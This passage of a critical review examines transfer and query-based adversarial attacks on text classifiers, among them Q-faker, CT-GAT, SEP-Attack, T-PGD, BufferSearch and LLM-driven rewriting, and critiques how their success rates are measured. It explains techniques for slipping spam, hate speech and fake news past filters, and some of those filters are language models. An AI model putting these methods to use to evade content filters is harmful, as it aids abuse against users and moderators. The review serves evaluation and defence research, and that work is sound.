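
The paper also looks at which words the generator changes. In the words-only version, about 36% of the replaced words are among the 20% of words that matter most to the classifier, compared with 20% if words were chosen at random. So the generator has learned something from other data about which words matter, but not a lot.

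A related test compares the most important fifth of words across models. BERT and RoBERTa have a Jaccard similarity of 0.508, so about half of the words on at least one of their lists are on both. Random lists score 0.125. RoBERTa and XLNet score 1.000, which would mean their lists are identical. That is hard to believe for two different models and may be an error.

### Q-faker: steering a language model

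*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's task but has no access to its outputs or training data. The surrogate is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with an added layer of about 1,000 parameters that classifies texts. The attacker trains only this layer, using a different labelled dataset for the same task. For example, to attack a SpamAssassin classifier, the attacker trains the layer on Enron emails.

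The experiments use four such pairs: SpamAssassin and Enron, EDENCE and FAS, CGFake and Amazon-LB, and Jigsaw and HSOL. This test is stricter than that of Yuan and colleagues, whose surrogates and victims were trained on the same texts.

Q-faker keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half of about the same length. Before each new token, it adjusts h, the internal values that GPT-2 stores for the words so far. The surrogate's loss L is high when it gives the true label a low probability, so Q-faker moves h in the direction that raises the loss:

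h ← h + 0.06 × ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step the same size. Q-faker takes ten steps, so h moves by at most 0.6 in total. The steps steer the text towards words that make the true label look less likely, without changing the text too abruptly. The technique comes from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020), which describes a method for making a language model write text with a chosen property.

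GPT-2 then computes new probabilities for the next token, and Q-faker mixes them with the old ones:

p(x) ∝ p_old(x)^(1−λ) × p_new(x)^λ

The old probabilities are included to keep the text fluent, but they have almost no influence because Na and colleagues set λ to 0.97. If two tokens have old probabilities of 60% and 40%, and steering changes them to 20% and 80%, the mixture gives 20.9% and 79.1%.

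### How much does the steering do?

With a single submission and no queries, Q-faker misled BERT victims on 54.6% of EDENCE texts and 43.3% of FAS texts, but only 5.1% of SpamAssassin emails and 0.7% of Enron emails. Text length may explain the difference. The EDENCE and FAS texts average 22 and 29 words, while the emails average over 300, so even half an email contains plenty of evidence that it is spam.

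Na and colleagues' ablation on Jigsaw raises doubts about the method, because success rose only slightly as they increased λ. At λ = 0, the steering would have no effect, and GPT-2 would finish the text as it normally does. If success is nearly as high there, most of it comes from throwing away half the text. Having plain GPT-2 finish the same half-texts would show how much the surrogate contributes.

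Keeping less than half of the original text raised the success rate further but made the result much less similar to the original. One would expect this if the deleted words were the reason for the original label.

Na and colleagues also retrained CT-GAT and gave it ten submissions per text. It succeeded on 4.1% of EDENCE texts, 10.0% of FAS texts, 1.1% of SpamAssassin emails and 0.2% of Enron emails. Q-faker had a higher success rate on all four datasets with one submission per text, though CT-GAT was about 2.7 points ahead on HSOL, which was part of its training data.

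On EDENCE, about one in 22 of CT-GAT's submissions succeeded in the original paper, but only one in 238 did in the rerun. Limiting each text to ten tries should have raised the success rate, because it cuts off the later tries on hard texts. The retrained generator may have been weaker, or a lower temperature may have made its changes more conservative. Either way, the size of Q-faker's lead is uncertain.

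### Transfer to other models

Na and colleagues also attacked victims built on RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT. Q-faker's success rate was mostly close to or higher than its rate against BERT, while CT-GAT's was always lower than its own rate against BERT.

In another test, the attacker could try CT-GAT on a BERT source model without a query limit and then submit the successful texts to a CNN trained on different data. Q-faker's surrogate was trained on the same data as the source model. The researchers also submitted texts to four language models that received only an instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent, with CT-GAT's first and Q-faker's second.

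| Victim | SpamAssassin | HSOL |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 11.2 → 23.5 | 43.2 → 49.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 → 2.9 | 8.5 → 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 → 13.0 | 7.6 → 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.2 → 8.0 | 7.1 → 8.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.3 → 11.3 | 3.2 → 42.8 |

On FAS, the rates against the CNN were 4.0% for CT-GAT and 64.6% for Q-faker. On Amazon-LB they were 4.2% and 6.4%, so Q-faker doesn't transfer well on every task.

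Q-faker may do well on HSOL because its rewrites lose the insults that made the posts hateful. HSOL posts average 14 words, of which Q-faker keeps about seven. If the insult isn't among them, a model that no longer calls the post hateful is right. This would also explain why LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma2 have nearly the same rates. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation unless it also tends to call harmless posts hateful.

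### The price of free rewriting

The next table shows how similar the altered texts are to the originals, measured by comparing their sentence vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. PWWS and BERT-Attack replace words one at a time.

| Dataset | PWWS | BERT-Attack | CT-GAT | Q-faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CGFake | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
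| HSOL | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Jigsaw | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The generators score lower on every dataset, and much lower on toxic language. The CT-GAT figures come from the doubtful rerun, but its figure for Amazon-LB is almost the same as the 0.73 that Lv, Dai and colleagues themselves report.

Q-faker's texts read better than CT-GAT's. On Amazon-LB, their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is 25.95, compared with 94.40 for CT-GAT and 1,280.94 for BERT-Attack. They also average about half a grammatical error fewer than the original texts, while CT-GAT's average almost nine more. Low perplexity is expected when a language model wrote half the text, and it doesn't measure whether the new half keeps the meaning of the half it replaced.

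The fluent text may also be harder to detect. A detector of adversarial texts had an F1 score of 51.8 out of 100 on Q-faker's output and 82.1 on BERT-Attack's. But it scored only 55.0 on TextFooler's, so a simple synonym attack evaded it nearly as well.

In one example, Q-faker changes an EDENCE sentence so that two people belong to "the same enrons group" instead of Enron's "office of the chairman". Na and colleagues present this as preserving the meaning, but the new version omits the chairman's office, which may have been what made the sentence sensitive.

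They also had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of altered texts. It judged that Q-faker preserved the meaning better than CT-GAT in 95 of 166 cases and better than BERT-Attack in 84, which is practically a tie. Such comparisons can't show whether either text preserves the meaning well, but in small tests of CT-GAT and Q-faker, human raters mostly thought the meaning was preserved.

### What the attacker has to prepare

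CT-GAT needs far more training than Q-faker. By Na and colleagues' count, CT-GAT trains 406 million parameters on 1.5 million adversarial texts, while Q-faker trains about 1,000 on ordinary labelled texts. Their figure of 0.2 million texts for Q-faker is roughly the total for all eight datasets, but an attacker targeting one task needs only one dataset, and the smallest has 2,081 training texts.

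An attacker can use a trained CT-GAT generator on a new task without further training or labels, whereas Q-faker needs a new labelled dataset and a new classification layer for every task. Both methods can attack any number of victims on the same task without further preparation. Like CT-GAT, VDBA needs no labels for a new task, but it has to train surrogates on each new collection of texts.

Q-faker also needs more computation for each text. Rewriting the second half of a 100-word review means generating at least 50 tokens, which takes about 500 gradient steps.

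### Language models that write the attack

*From Insight to Exploit*, published in November 2025, uses a large language model to rewrite texts. The model explains why a classifier flagged a text, writes instructions for changing it, follows them, and scores how similar the result is to the original. The classifier is the same language model with a different prompt, and it labels each new version. The attack revises a text for up to eight rounds.

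This process requires queries, but to a model that the attacker can choose. For the transfer test, the researchers submitted the texts that had fooled this model to classifiers that were not used to generate them. The table gives the texts' success rates in per cent.

| Texts | Written with Llama-3-70B | Written with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Other spam | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Hate speech | 100.0 | 100.0 |
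| Toxic comments | 90.9 | 68.5 |
| Fake news | 100.0 | 72.0 |

These are the highest transfer rates of any case so far, but they leave out every text that failed on the first model. For SMS spam written with GPT-4o, the figures fit 51 of 99 messages succeeding on the first model and 44 of those 51 transferring to the unqueried spam classifier. That is a success rate of 44% across all 99 messages. The unqueried classifier recognised only 90.16% of the unaltered messages, so it may have misclassified a few of the 44 even without the attack.

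The new victims included a BERT classifier for toxic comments and a hate speech classifier from 2017, but no large language models like GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues found that texts made against BERT-family models mislead older architectures more often than the reverse, so transfer to these victims may be the easier direction. The test doesn't show whether the texts would transfer from one large language model to another.

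A more serious problem is that the rewriting can remove the meaning that the correct label depends on. In one hate speech example, the instructions tell the model to remove any hateful or offensive language, and it replaces an insult with "this person". Any accurate classifier should then change its label, so a transfer rate of 100% is unsurprising. In a fake news example, the claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee becomes the claim that he supported it, which could be true even if the original claim is false.

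*From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges that the toxic texts became less aggressive, that the spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some fake news gained invented details. It suggests that a spammer could put the contact details back by hand. Doing so might also bring back the original label, and the transfer test doesn't cover messages edited this way.

The paper is right to reject similarity scores based on sentence vectors. One such measure gives 0.82 for two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", but only 0.29 for a spam message and its rewrite, although both contain a request to call the same number. The same weakness affects the scores for CT-GAT and Q-faker. The language model's own scores are no more reliable. On average, Llama-3-70B rated the similarity of its own hate speech rewrites at 7.7 out of 10, and GPT-4o rated its own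 at 8.6.

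## What the reported success rates show

Six of the attacks described so far mislead the victim about half the time, with rates between 48.6% and 58.8%, taking one main result for each attack. Ranking the attacks by these rates would be a mistake, because the papers differ in what access the attacker has and how success is counted.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Surrogate's data | Submissions per text | Reported figure |
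|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 22,142 queries beforehand | Amazon reviews, labelled by the victim | 1 | 48.6% of altered TP-US reviews misclassified |
| Yuan and colleagues, GloVe classifiers | None while crafting | The victim's training set | 1 | 50.3% of AG News texts that had already misled the surrogate |
| SEP-Attack | None while crafting | Probably the victim's training set | 10 | 58.8% of AG News texts that BERT had classified correctly |
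| VDBA | None while crafting | The texts under attack, without labels | 1 | 52.08% success on SST5, which has five labels |
| CT-GAT | Learns whether each version worked | Earlier attacks, mostly on other tasks | 54.5 on average | 56.2% success on Amazon-LB |
| Q-faker | None while crafting | Another dataset for the same task | 1 | 54.6% success on EDENCE |
| Explain2Attack | Confidence scores throughout | Yelp reviews | 873.5 on average | 11.32% accuracy left on IMDB |

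SEP-Attack's rate is four points higher than Q-faker's, but it had ten tries per text and Q-faker had only one. Q-faker could rewrite half the text, though. The last row uses a measure on which lower is better, and converting it into a success rate requires the victim's accuracy before the attack. For example, when Lv and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 11.2%, so the attack succeeded on 1 − 11.2/90.9, or 87.7%, of the reviews BERT had classified correctly.

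Attacks on topic models don't fit in the table at all, because there is no wrong label to count.

### Errors that the attack didn't cause

He and colleagues' victim misclassifies 14.5% of TP-US reviews before anyone alters them. If those reviews stayed in the test, some of the 48.6% has nothing to do with the attack. Let e be the share of texts that the victim gets wrong beforehand and m the share it gets wrong afterwards. Assuming that no alteration happens to repair an error, the attack's success rate on the remaining texts is

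s = (m − e) / (1 − e)

For TP-US this gives (48.6 − 14.5) / 85.5, or 39.9%. The other three victims make fewer errors, so their rates fall less, from 35.5% to 32.5% on Yelp, from 47.5% to 44.4% on AG News, and from 64.9% to 63.8% on Blog. The attack seems to work slightly better on TP-US than on AG News before the correction, but it works better on AG News after it.

The success rates of weak attacks fall the most. DeepWordBug's rate on TP-US falls from 18.4% to 4.6%, so most of its apparent success could be errors the victim was making anyway.

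The paper doesn't say whether such reviews stayed in. He and colleagues define their measure as the victim's misclassification rate on adversarial texts, which suggests that the reviews did stay in. But a table caption describes the same figure as the percentage of adversarial examples that transferred from the copy, which could mean that the researchers counted only texts that had misled the copy. If they did remove the reviews that the victim had already misclassified, the 48.6% needs no correction.

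Even a test restricted to correctly classified texts can overstate an attack's success, because some labels will change after almost any edit. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for an attack called T-PGD. (This is not the Yuan who compared 63 classifiers.) T-PGD converts a text into vectors, shifts them along the gradient of a local BERT model, and turns the result back into words. It then submits promising versions to the victim until one works. As a control, the researchers replaced the gradient with random noise of the same mean and variance.

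On film-review sentences that the victims had classified correctly, T-PGD succeeded 97.0% of the time against BERT and 94.8% against RoBERTa. Random noise succeeded 47.5% of the time against BERT and 56.6% against RoBERTa, about the same rate as most of the attacks in the table. The noisy texts were less similar to the originals, and the control presumably allowed repeated submissions, as T-PGD does, so a single random edit would succeed less often. But a success rate of 50% is still hard to interpret without a control run on the same texts under the same limits.

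### Repeated submissions

If each altered version of a text has a 20% chance of misleading the victim, and the versions succeed or fail independently, at least one of five works 67% of the time and at least one of ten works 89% of the time. Real versions tend to fail together, as VDBA's surrogates do, which lowers these rates. For example, if a quarter of the texts are easy, with a 65% chance per version, and the rest are hard, with a 5% chance, the average is still 20%, but at least one of five versions works on only 42% of texts.

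SEP-Attack succeeds 58.8% of the time on AG News with ten submissions. By the same calculation, each version would succeed 8.5% of the time if the ten were independent. They are not independent, so the actual rate for a single submission is probably higher, but the paper doesn't tabulate it.

T-PGD's success rate can depend heavily on repeated submissions to the victim. Against an XLNet classifier, it succeeded 97.3% of the time with an average of 211 submissions per text, and 89.3% of the time when a lower limit on its search steps cut the average to about 90. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues call this a transfer attack because the gradients come from the local model. In a stricter test, they crafted texts by attacking BERT and then tried them on RoBERTa. The success rate was 45.3%, compared with 94.8% when T-PGD could keep submitting versions to RoBERTa.

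A test can reasonably allow several submissions, since a spammer can easily send ten versions of a message and may not care which one arrives. Someone submitting a conference paper, however, usually gets one try. A success rate is useful for judging either case only if the study reports how many tries it allowed.

### Choosing the surrogate after the results are in

An attacker who cannot query the victim has to choose a surrogate without knowing how well it will work. Researchers usually try several surrogates and can see all the results, so they may report a success rate that no such attacker could count on.

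In Yuan and colleagues' tests of 63 classifiers, four types of surrogate had transfer rates from 17.4% to 39.6% against BERT-family victims on AG News, with BERT-family surrogates the highest. A paper that tried all four types and reported the best would give 39.6%, but an attacker who picked a type at random could expect the average, 24.3%.

The higher figure is fair if the attacker had a reason to choose a BERT-family surrogate in advance, say because most companies were using BERT at the time. The objection is to choosing the surrogate after seeing the results, and a reader can't tell from the final number when the choice was made.

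Hossam and colleagues reported results from only the best surrogate dataset for each of Explain2Attack's victims. The T-PGD paper is more informative because it reports the success rates against BERT for all three datasets used to train the local model: 97.0% with the victim's own dataset, 96.4% with Amazon reviews and 93.3% with IMDB. The choice of dataset changed the rate by less than four points, although the repeated submissions may have hidden a larger difference.

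Choosing settings raises the same issue as choosing surrogates. To decide how far SEP-Attack should overshoot its limit on changes, Liu and colleagues compared its success rates against BERT, a victim in the main experiment. They passed over a slightly more successful setting that was slower. An attacker couldn't have made this comparison without the victim's answers, but could have used RoBERTa, one of the surrogates, as a stand-in victim and chosen the setting that worked best on it.

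### Do people still give the same label?

All these rates are valid only if the original label is still right after the alteration. Jin and colleagues present TextFooler as preserving a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Later studies with more judges or more pointed questions were less favourable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which evaluated several attacks, also found that the altered texts often read unnaturally and didn't properly keep their labels.

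In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed each of 100 successful texts per combination of attack and dataset, beside its original, to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

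They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Strict thresholds also reject some good synonyms, so a better filter would probably let more attacks succeed.

The same experiments show that loose limits can change which method looks better. TextFooler's paper had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's paper. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

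Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had crowdworkers rate single word replacements instead of whole texts. They argue that people comparing two long texts that differ in a few words will call them similar without looking closely at the changes. For each of four attacks, the crowdworkers rated 100 replacements, each shown with a little of the surrounding text, on a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement passed if its average score reached "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved.

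TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements scored above that level. An attack usually makes several replacements, and the researchers count a text as valid only if every replacement passes. If each has an independent 24% chance of passing, two both pass 5.8% of the time and three all pass 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of words each attack changes, the researchers estimate that 1% to 4% of successful attacks are valid.

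That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that whether one replacement is acceptable is independent of the others in the same text. They argue that it is probably too high, since several changes together are more likely to disturb a reader than one. It could also be too low. Some texts have many words with good synonyms and others have hardly any, so acceptable replacements should tend to occur in the same texts. In the extreme case, where a text's replacements all pass or all fail, the share of valid TextFooler texts would be nearer 24% than 4%.

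*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of these studies. In it, 378 people judged more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave the correct sentiment label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The paper describes the other 28.1% of altered texts as ones that participants would put in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the correction for natural errors applies here too. With that correction, the alterations account for a loss of about 19% of the labels that people would otherwise have got right.

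The two studies have four attacks in common.

| Attack | Replacements that keep the meaning, Hauser and colleagues (%) | Texts that people label correctly, Dyrmishi and colleagues (%) | Texts that people think a computer altered, Dyrmishi and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| PWWS | 13 | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 3 | 55.4 | 50.6 |

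Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they use different standards. One found that hardly any of TextFooler's texts keep the full meaning of the originals, while the other found that people label them almost as accurately as the originals. Both can be true because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. Sentiment classifiers only have to predict the label, so the estimate of 1% to 4% understates how many attacks expose a real error. The stricter standard makes more sense for fake news, where changing one word can turn a false claim into a true one.

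BAE makes the least suspicious texts of the four, but people also mislabel its texts most often. It uses a language model to find words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" fit most film reviews equally well, so a text that reads naturally may have the wrong meaning.

Human labelling accuracy also varies a good deal between studies. In the T-PGD paper, three judges correctly labelled 92% of the original sentences, 68% of those altered by T-PGD and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack, where guessing would give about 50%. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 71.1% for BERT-Attack, using many more judges and different reviews. Scaling the attacks' success rates against BERT by the T-PGD paper's human accuracy, relative to the 92% for original sentences, would lower T-PGD's rate from 97.0% to about 72% and BERT-Attack's from 90.4% to about 47%. This adjustment is rough because the judges saw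 only 100 texts from each attack.

### Does an adversarial text have to read naturally?

In the largest study, participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people read the altered texts. Spam, phishing and fake news that get past a filter work only if a human reader understands and believes them.

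An attacker could reply that a text only has to serve its purpose. Buyers of counterfeit goods may not mind a badly written advertisement if they can tell what is for sale and where to get it. Morris and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know about the alteration and don't care as long as the content is intact. Someone who sends a million messages may be satisfied if a few people respond, even if most readers notice something odd.

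The reply is right about naturalness, at least for some kinds of abuse, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the criteria should depend on the threat. Phishing is harder for the attacker, since an odd phrase in a message from "your bank" may give it away. But the reply doesn't apply to changes of meaning like those in *From Insight to Exploit*, where spam often lost its links and hate speech lost its insults.

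It also does little to support the many results on film reviews, because nobody gains anything when a classifier misreads a garbled review from a public dataset. Those experiments are useful as evidence about the classifier, but only if the original label is still correct for the altered review.

### A fairer test

None of the attacks in the table was reported with a test that addresses all of these problems. Such a test could work as follows.

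1. Before sending anything to the victim, the researchers fix the surrogate, its training data and every setting. They can tune the attack on a stand-in victim of their own. If they plan to try several surrogates, they publish the result for each.

2. They attack only texts that the victim classifies correctly. A language model may give different answers to the same text, so they submit each original several times and keep those it gets right every time.

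3. They count every submission, including failures, and report success after one, five and ten. Competing attacks get the same number of tries and the same limits on how much they may change.

4. They run a control that replaces the same number of words, chosen at random, with random synonyms from the same list. It gets as many submissions as the attack. If the attack succeeds on 50% of texts and the control on 20%, choosing words and synonyms with the surrogate added 30 points.

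5. People label the successful texts, mixed with originals and control texts, without knowing which are which. A success counts only if most of them still give the original label. If naturalness matters for the threat in question, other people should judge it, as in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), which used separate raters for sentiment and naturalness. For spam, the judges would also check that the offer and the contact details are still there.

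With 500 texts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish two attacks whose success rates differ by two or three points.

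## Do transfer attacks share the drawbacks of learned salience?

In a review of earlier ways to save queries, Lv and colleagues write that transfer attacks "have the same drawbacks as E2A" (Explain2Attack), but they give the comparison only one sentence. The drawbacks they list for learned salience are that it "might be sensitive to the dataset selection and training quality", and that the extra training takes a lot of effort and scales poorly to large language systems.

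The paper cites no measurement and reports no experiment to support this remark. The remark still deserves some weight because three of the paper's six authors had already built a transfer attack, the 2022 attack on topic models, and presumably knew how much work it takes to build a surrogate.

Transfer attacks only partly share the drawbacks of learned salience. Both methods use one model to predict how another will react, so both go wrong when the two models differ. An attacker who uses learned salience discovers a mistake from the victim's answers and has to make extra queries, whereas a transfer attacker doesn't discover it before submitting the text, and the attack fails. The drawbacks of cost and scale apply to some transfer attacks and hardly at all to others.

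### How BufferSearch saves queries

BufferSearch ranks words as TextFooler does, by deleting each one in turn and querying the victim. It saves queries in the second stage, where it keeps a table of the replacements it has tried on earlier texts and how far each one lowered the victim's confidence. If the table has no entry for a word, BufferSearch tries all its synonyms, up to 50. Otherwise it sorts the recorded synonyms by their average effect and takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a cut-off. It keeps only the synonyms that did clearly better than the cut-off, as judged by Welch's t-test:

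t = (m_c − m_p) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_p²/n_p)

For a candidate c and the cut-off p, m is the average fall in confidence, s² is its variance and n is the number of trials. Suppose both have ten trials and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the cut-off's average is 0.12. A candidate that averages 0.20 gets t = 1.79, well above the threshold of about 0.53, so BufferSearch keeps it. A candidate that averages 0.13 gets 0.22, so BufferSearch drops it. With 50 synonyms, at most 14 can remain.

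This table is also a way of learning from other texts, so an attacker with a single text starts with an empty table and saves almost nothing. But the records come from the victim, so they can't contain the quirks of some other model. The table doesn't need to be very large either, since larger tables helped only slightly when Lv and colleagues filled it from between 1,000 and 10,000 extra texts.

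### Why both methods can choose the wrong word

An attacker wants to know how changing a word would affect the victim's output. TextFooler and BufferSearch measure this on the victim, while Explain2Attack and transfer attacks estimate it from another model. The estimate is useful only if both models depend on the same words.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, expressed this as a formula for numerical inputs such as images. Let ℓ(x) be the victim's loss on an input x, which rises as the victim moves away from the true label. A small change δ raises the loss by about

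δ · ∇ℓ(x)

where the gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists how strongly the loss responds to each feature of the input. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near x. An attacker who knew the victim's gradient would change the input in exactly that direction. A transfer attacker has to use the surrogate's gradient instead. If ε is the size of the change and θ the angle between the two gradients, the victim's loss rises by about

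ε × ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ × cos θ

The cosine gives the share of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the attack would make the victim more confident in the true label. The length of the victim's gradient, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖, depends only on the victim and the input, so the choice of surrogate does not affect it.

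Demontis and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten eights and nines and on Android apps, some malicious. For the digits, the victim and the surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 pictures each, and the attacker made no queries. When the gradients of two classifiers were more closely aligned, the changes that misled them were more similar, and a transfer attack came closer to the effect of a direct one. The malware tests confirmed the main findings. The paper has no experiments on text.

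The formula fits text only loosely. Replacing a word changes the input by a large step, so a linear approximation may predict its effect badly. The formula also requires both models to receive the same features, which Demontis and colleagues assume the attacker knows. A WordCNN and BERT split a text into different pieces, so their gradients have different entries and the angle between them is undefined. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues found that tokenization affects transfer more than anything else they varied.

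The malware test is the closest to a text attack. The attacker could only add features to an app, at most 30 out of 5,000, much as a word attack changes only a few words. With so few changes, the overall angle matters less than whether the surrogate's highest-ranked features are also important to the victim.

### A three-word example

Suppose the victim and the surrogate both label a text positive when its score is above zero, and each word adds a fixed amount to the score.

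| | Word one | Word two | Word three | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Surrogate | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.6 |

The victim and the surrogate both score the text 1.6, but the victim's score comes mostly from the first word and the surrogate's mostly from the second. An attacker who compared only these scores would think the surrogate matched the victim perfectly. Replacing a word removes its contribution to the score.

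A transfer attack replaces word two, which lowers the surrogate's score to −0.2. The surrogate now labels the text negative, so the attacker submits it. The victim's score falls only to 1.2, so the victim still labels the text positive.

An attacker who uses the surrogate only to rank the words, as in learned salience, makes the same first mistake. The surrogate ranks word two highest, and replacing it leaves the victim's score at 1.2. But this attacker queries the victim, sees that the label hasn't changed, and moves on to word one. The victim's score falls to −0.8 and the attack succeeds. Both methods make the mistake because they rely on the surrogate, but the transfer attack can't correct it without querying the victim.

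TextFooler would have replaced only word one, lowering the victim's score to −0.4. If each word has one synonym, TextFooler needs five queries, including one for the unaltered text. The attack with the learned ranking needs three queries but changes an extra word. Explain2Attack's results mostly follow the same pattern.

The example also shows why a poor surrogate can weaken a text attack. The cosine between the two models' word weights is 0.46, so an attack that could change all three contributions slightly would keep almost half its effect. A transfer attack that can change only one word keeps 20% of its effect, because it removes 0.4 from the victim's score when the right word would have removed 2.0.

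A transfer attacker can partly make up for the missing feedback by changing the input more than is needed to fool the surrogate. Replacing word one as well lowers the surrogate's score to −0.7 and the victim's to −0.8. SEP-Attack and Nizar and Kobren's attack on question answering both continue past the surrogate's first error. Demontis and colleagues also pushed their inputs as far past the surrogate's decision boundary as the limit on changes allowed, because confident errors are more likely to transfer. But the attacker doesn't know when to stop, and each extra change may damage the text's meaning.

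Surrogate ensembles can help in a similar way. Suppose a second surrogate has the same bias and gives the words 1.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker targets the average of the two surrogates' scores. Replacing word two leaves that average at 0.45, which is still positive, so the attack continues and replaces word one, which makes the victim misclassify the text too.

### BufferSearch's texts on other models

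Lv and colleagues ran one transfer experiment, although they don't connect it with their claim. They tested the texts that BufferSearch had made for each model on the other two. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Texts | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Unaltered | 78.0 | 80.7 | 90.4 |
| MR | Made for the WordCNN | 1.5 | 54.0 | 85.7 |
| MR | Made for the WordLSTM | 51.3 | 1.2 | 84.5 |
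| MR | Made for BERT | 57.7 | 59.6 | 10.5 |
| Yelp | Unaltered | 94.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Yelp | Made for the WordCNN | 1.2 | 83.2 | 91.3 |
| Yelp | Made for the WordLSTM | 80.3 | 1.7 | 90.4 |
| Yelp | Made for BERT | 85.0 | 85.1 | 1.9 |
| IMDB | Unaltered | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| IMDB | Made for the WordCNN | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| IMDB | Made for the WordLSTM | 81.0 | 0.3 | 81.7 |
| IMDB | Made for BERT | 70.5 | 83.3 | 11.7 |

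On MR, a direct attack lowers BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 10.5%, but texts made for the WordCNN lower it only to 85.7%. The drop is 4.7 points instead of 79.9, or about 94% smaller.

These texts weren't designed to transfer, though. BufferSearch stops as soon as its own victim's label changes, and if several versions succeed, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original. Attacks built for transfer do far better against BERT on the same dataset. Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules succeeded 58.3% of the time, and SEP-Attack succeeded 70.2% with ten submissions. The papers use different victims and different limits on changes, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

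In five of the six pairings of BERT with an older model, texts made for BERT harm the older model more than texts made for the older model harm BERT. On MR, for example, the WordCNN loses 20.3 points on texts made for BERT. Yuan and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on AG News and suggested that models like BERT resist transfer because they spread their attention over more words.

The three-word example shows how that could work. A third model with the same bias might give each word about 0.87. Replacing any one word would leave its score at about 0.73, so an attack on it needs two replacements. A text made for the original victim fails on this model because only word one is replaced. In the other direction, two of the three possible pairs of replacements include word one, and texts with either pair would also mislead the original victim. BufferSearch's figures are consistent with this explanation,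 since it changed 18.1% of the words in MR reviews when attacking BERT and 12.7% when attacking the WordCNN.

The table can't show whether Lv and colleagues' claim is true, because it compares surrogates with different architectures, which isn't among the drawbacks they list, and includes no attack with learned salience. A direct test would use the same surrogate to rank words for a query-based attack and to craft texts for a transfer attack. Researchers could then repeat both attacks with surrogates trained on less suitable data, and compare how many more queries the query-based attack needs with how much less often the transfer attack succeeds. Neither Lv and colleagues nor Hossam and colleagues ran this test.

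### The choice of data

The complaint about data holds for most transfer attacks. The clearest evidence comes from the copy that He and colleagues made of the Blog classifier. Querying with news articles instead of reviews lowered the copy's accuracy by nearly 52 points at half the standard query budget, but by only about five points at five times the standard budget. An attacker can therefore make up for unsuitable texts by sending more of them, but only if the attacker can query the victim.

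These figures measure accuracy on ordinary texts. For the transfer tests, He and colleagues used only the source that had produced the better copy. Similarly, Hossam and colleagues reported Explain2Attack's results only for the best surrogate dataset. Neither paper shows how well its attack works with a less suitable source or dataset.

VDBA doesn't need a labelled dataset, but it still has this problem because its groups of texts may not match the victim's categories. Its low success rate on TREC6 questions suggests such a mismatch.

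The kind of data used to train a surrogate may matter more than the amount. Demontis and colleagues found that surrogate digit classifiers trained on a fifth of the images produced attacks that transferred about as well as those from classifiers trained on the full set. But the images came from the same collection as the victim's, so this result doesn't show what happens when the attacker has a different kind of data. In text, T-PGD performed only slightly worse with other review datasets, but this is weak evidence because its repeated submissions to the victim may have hidden a larger difference.

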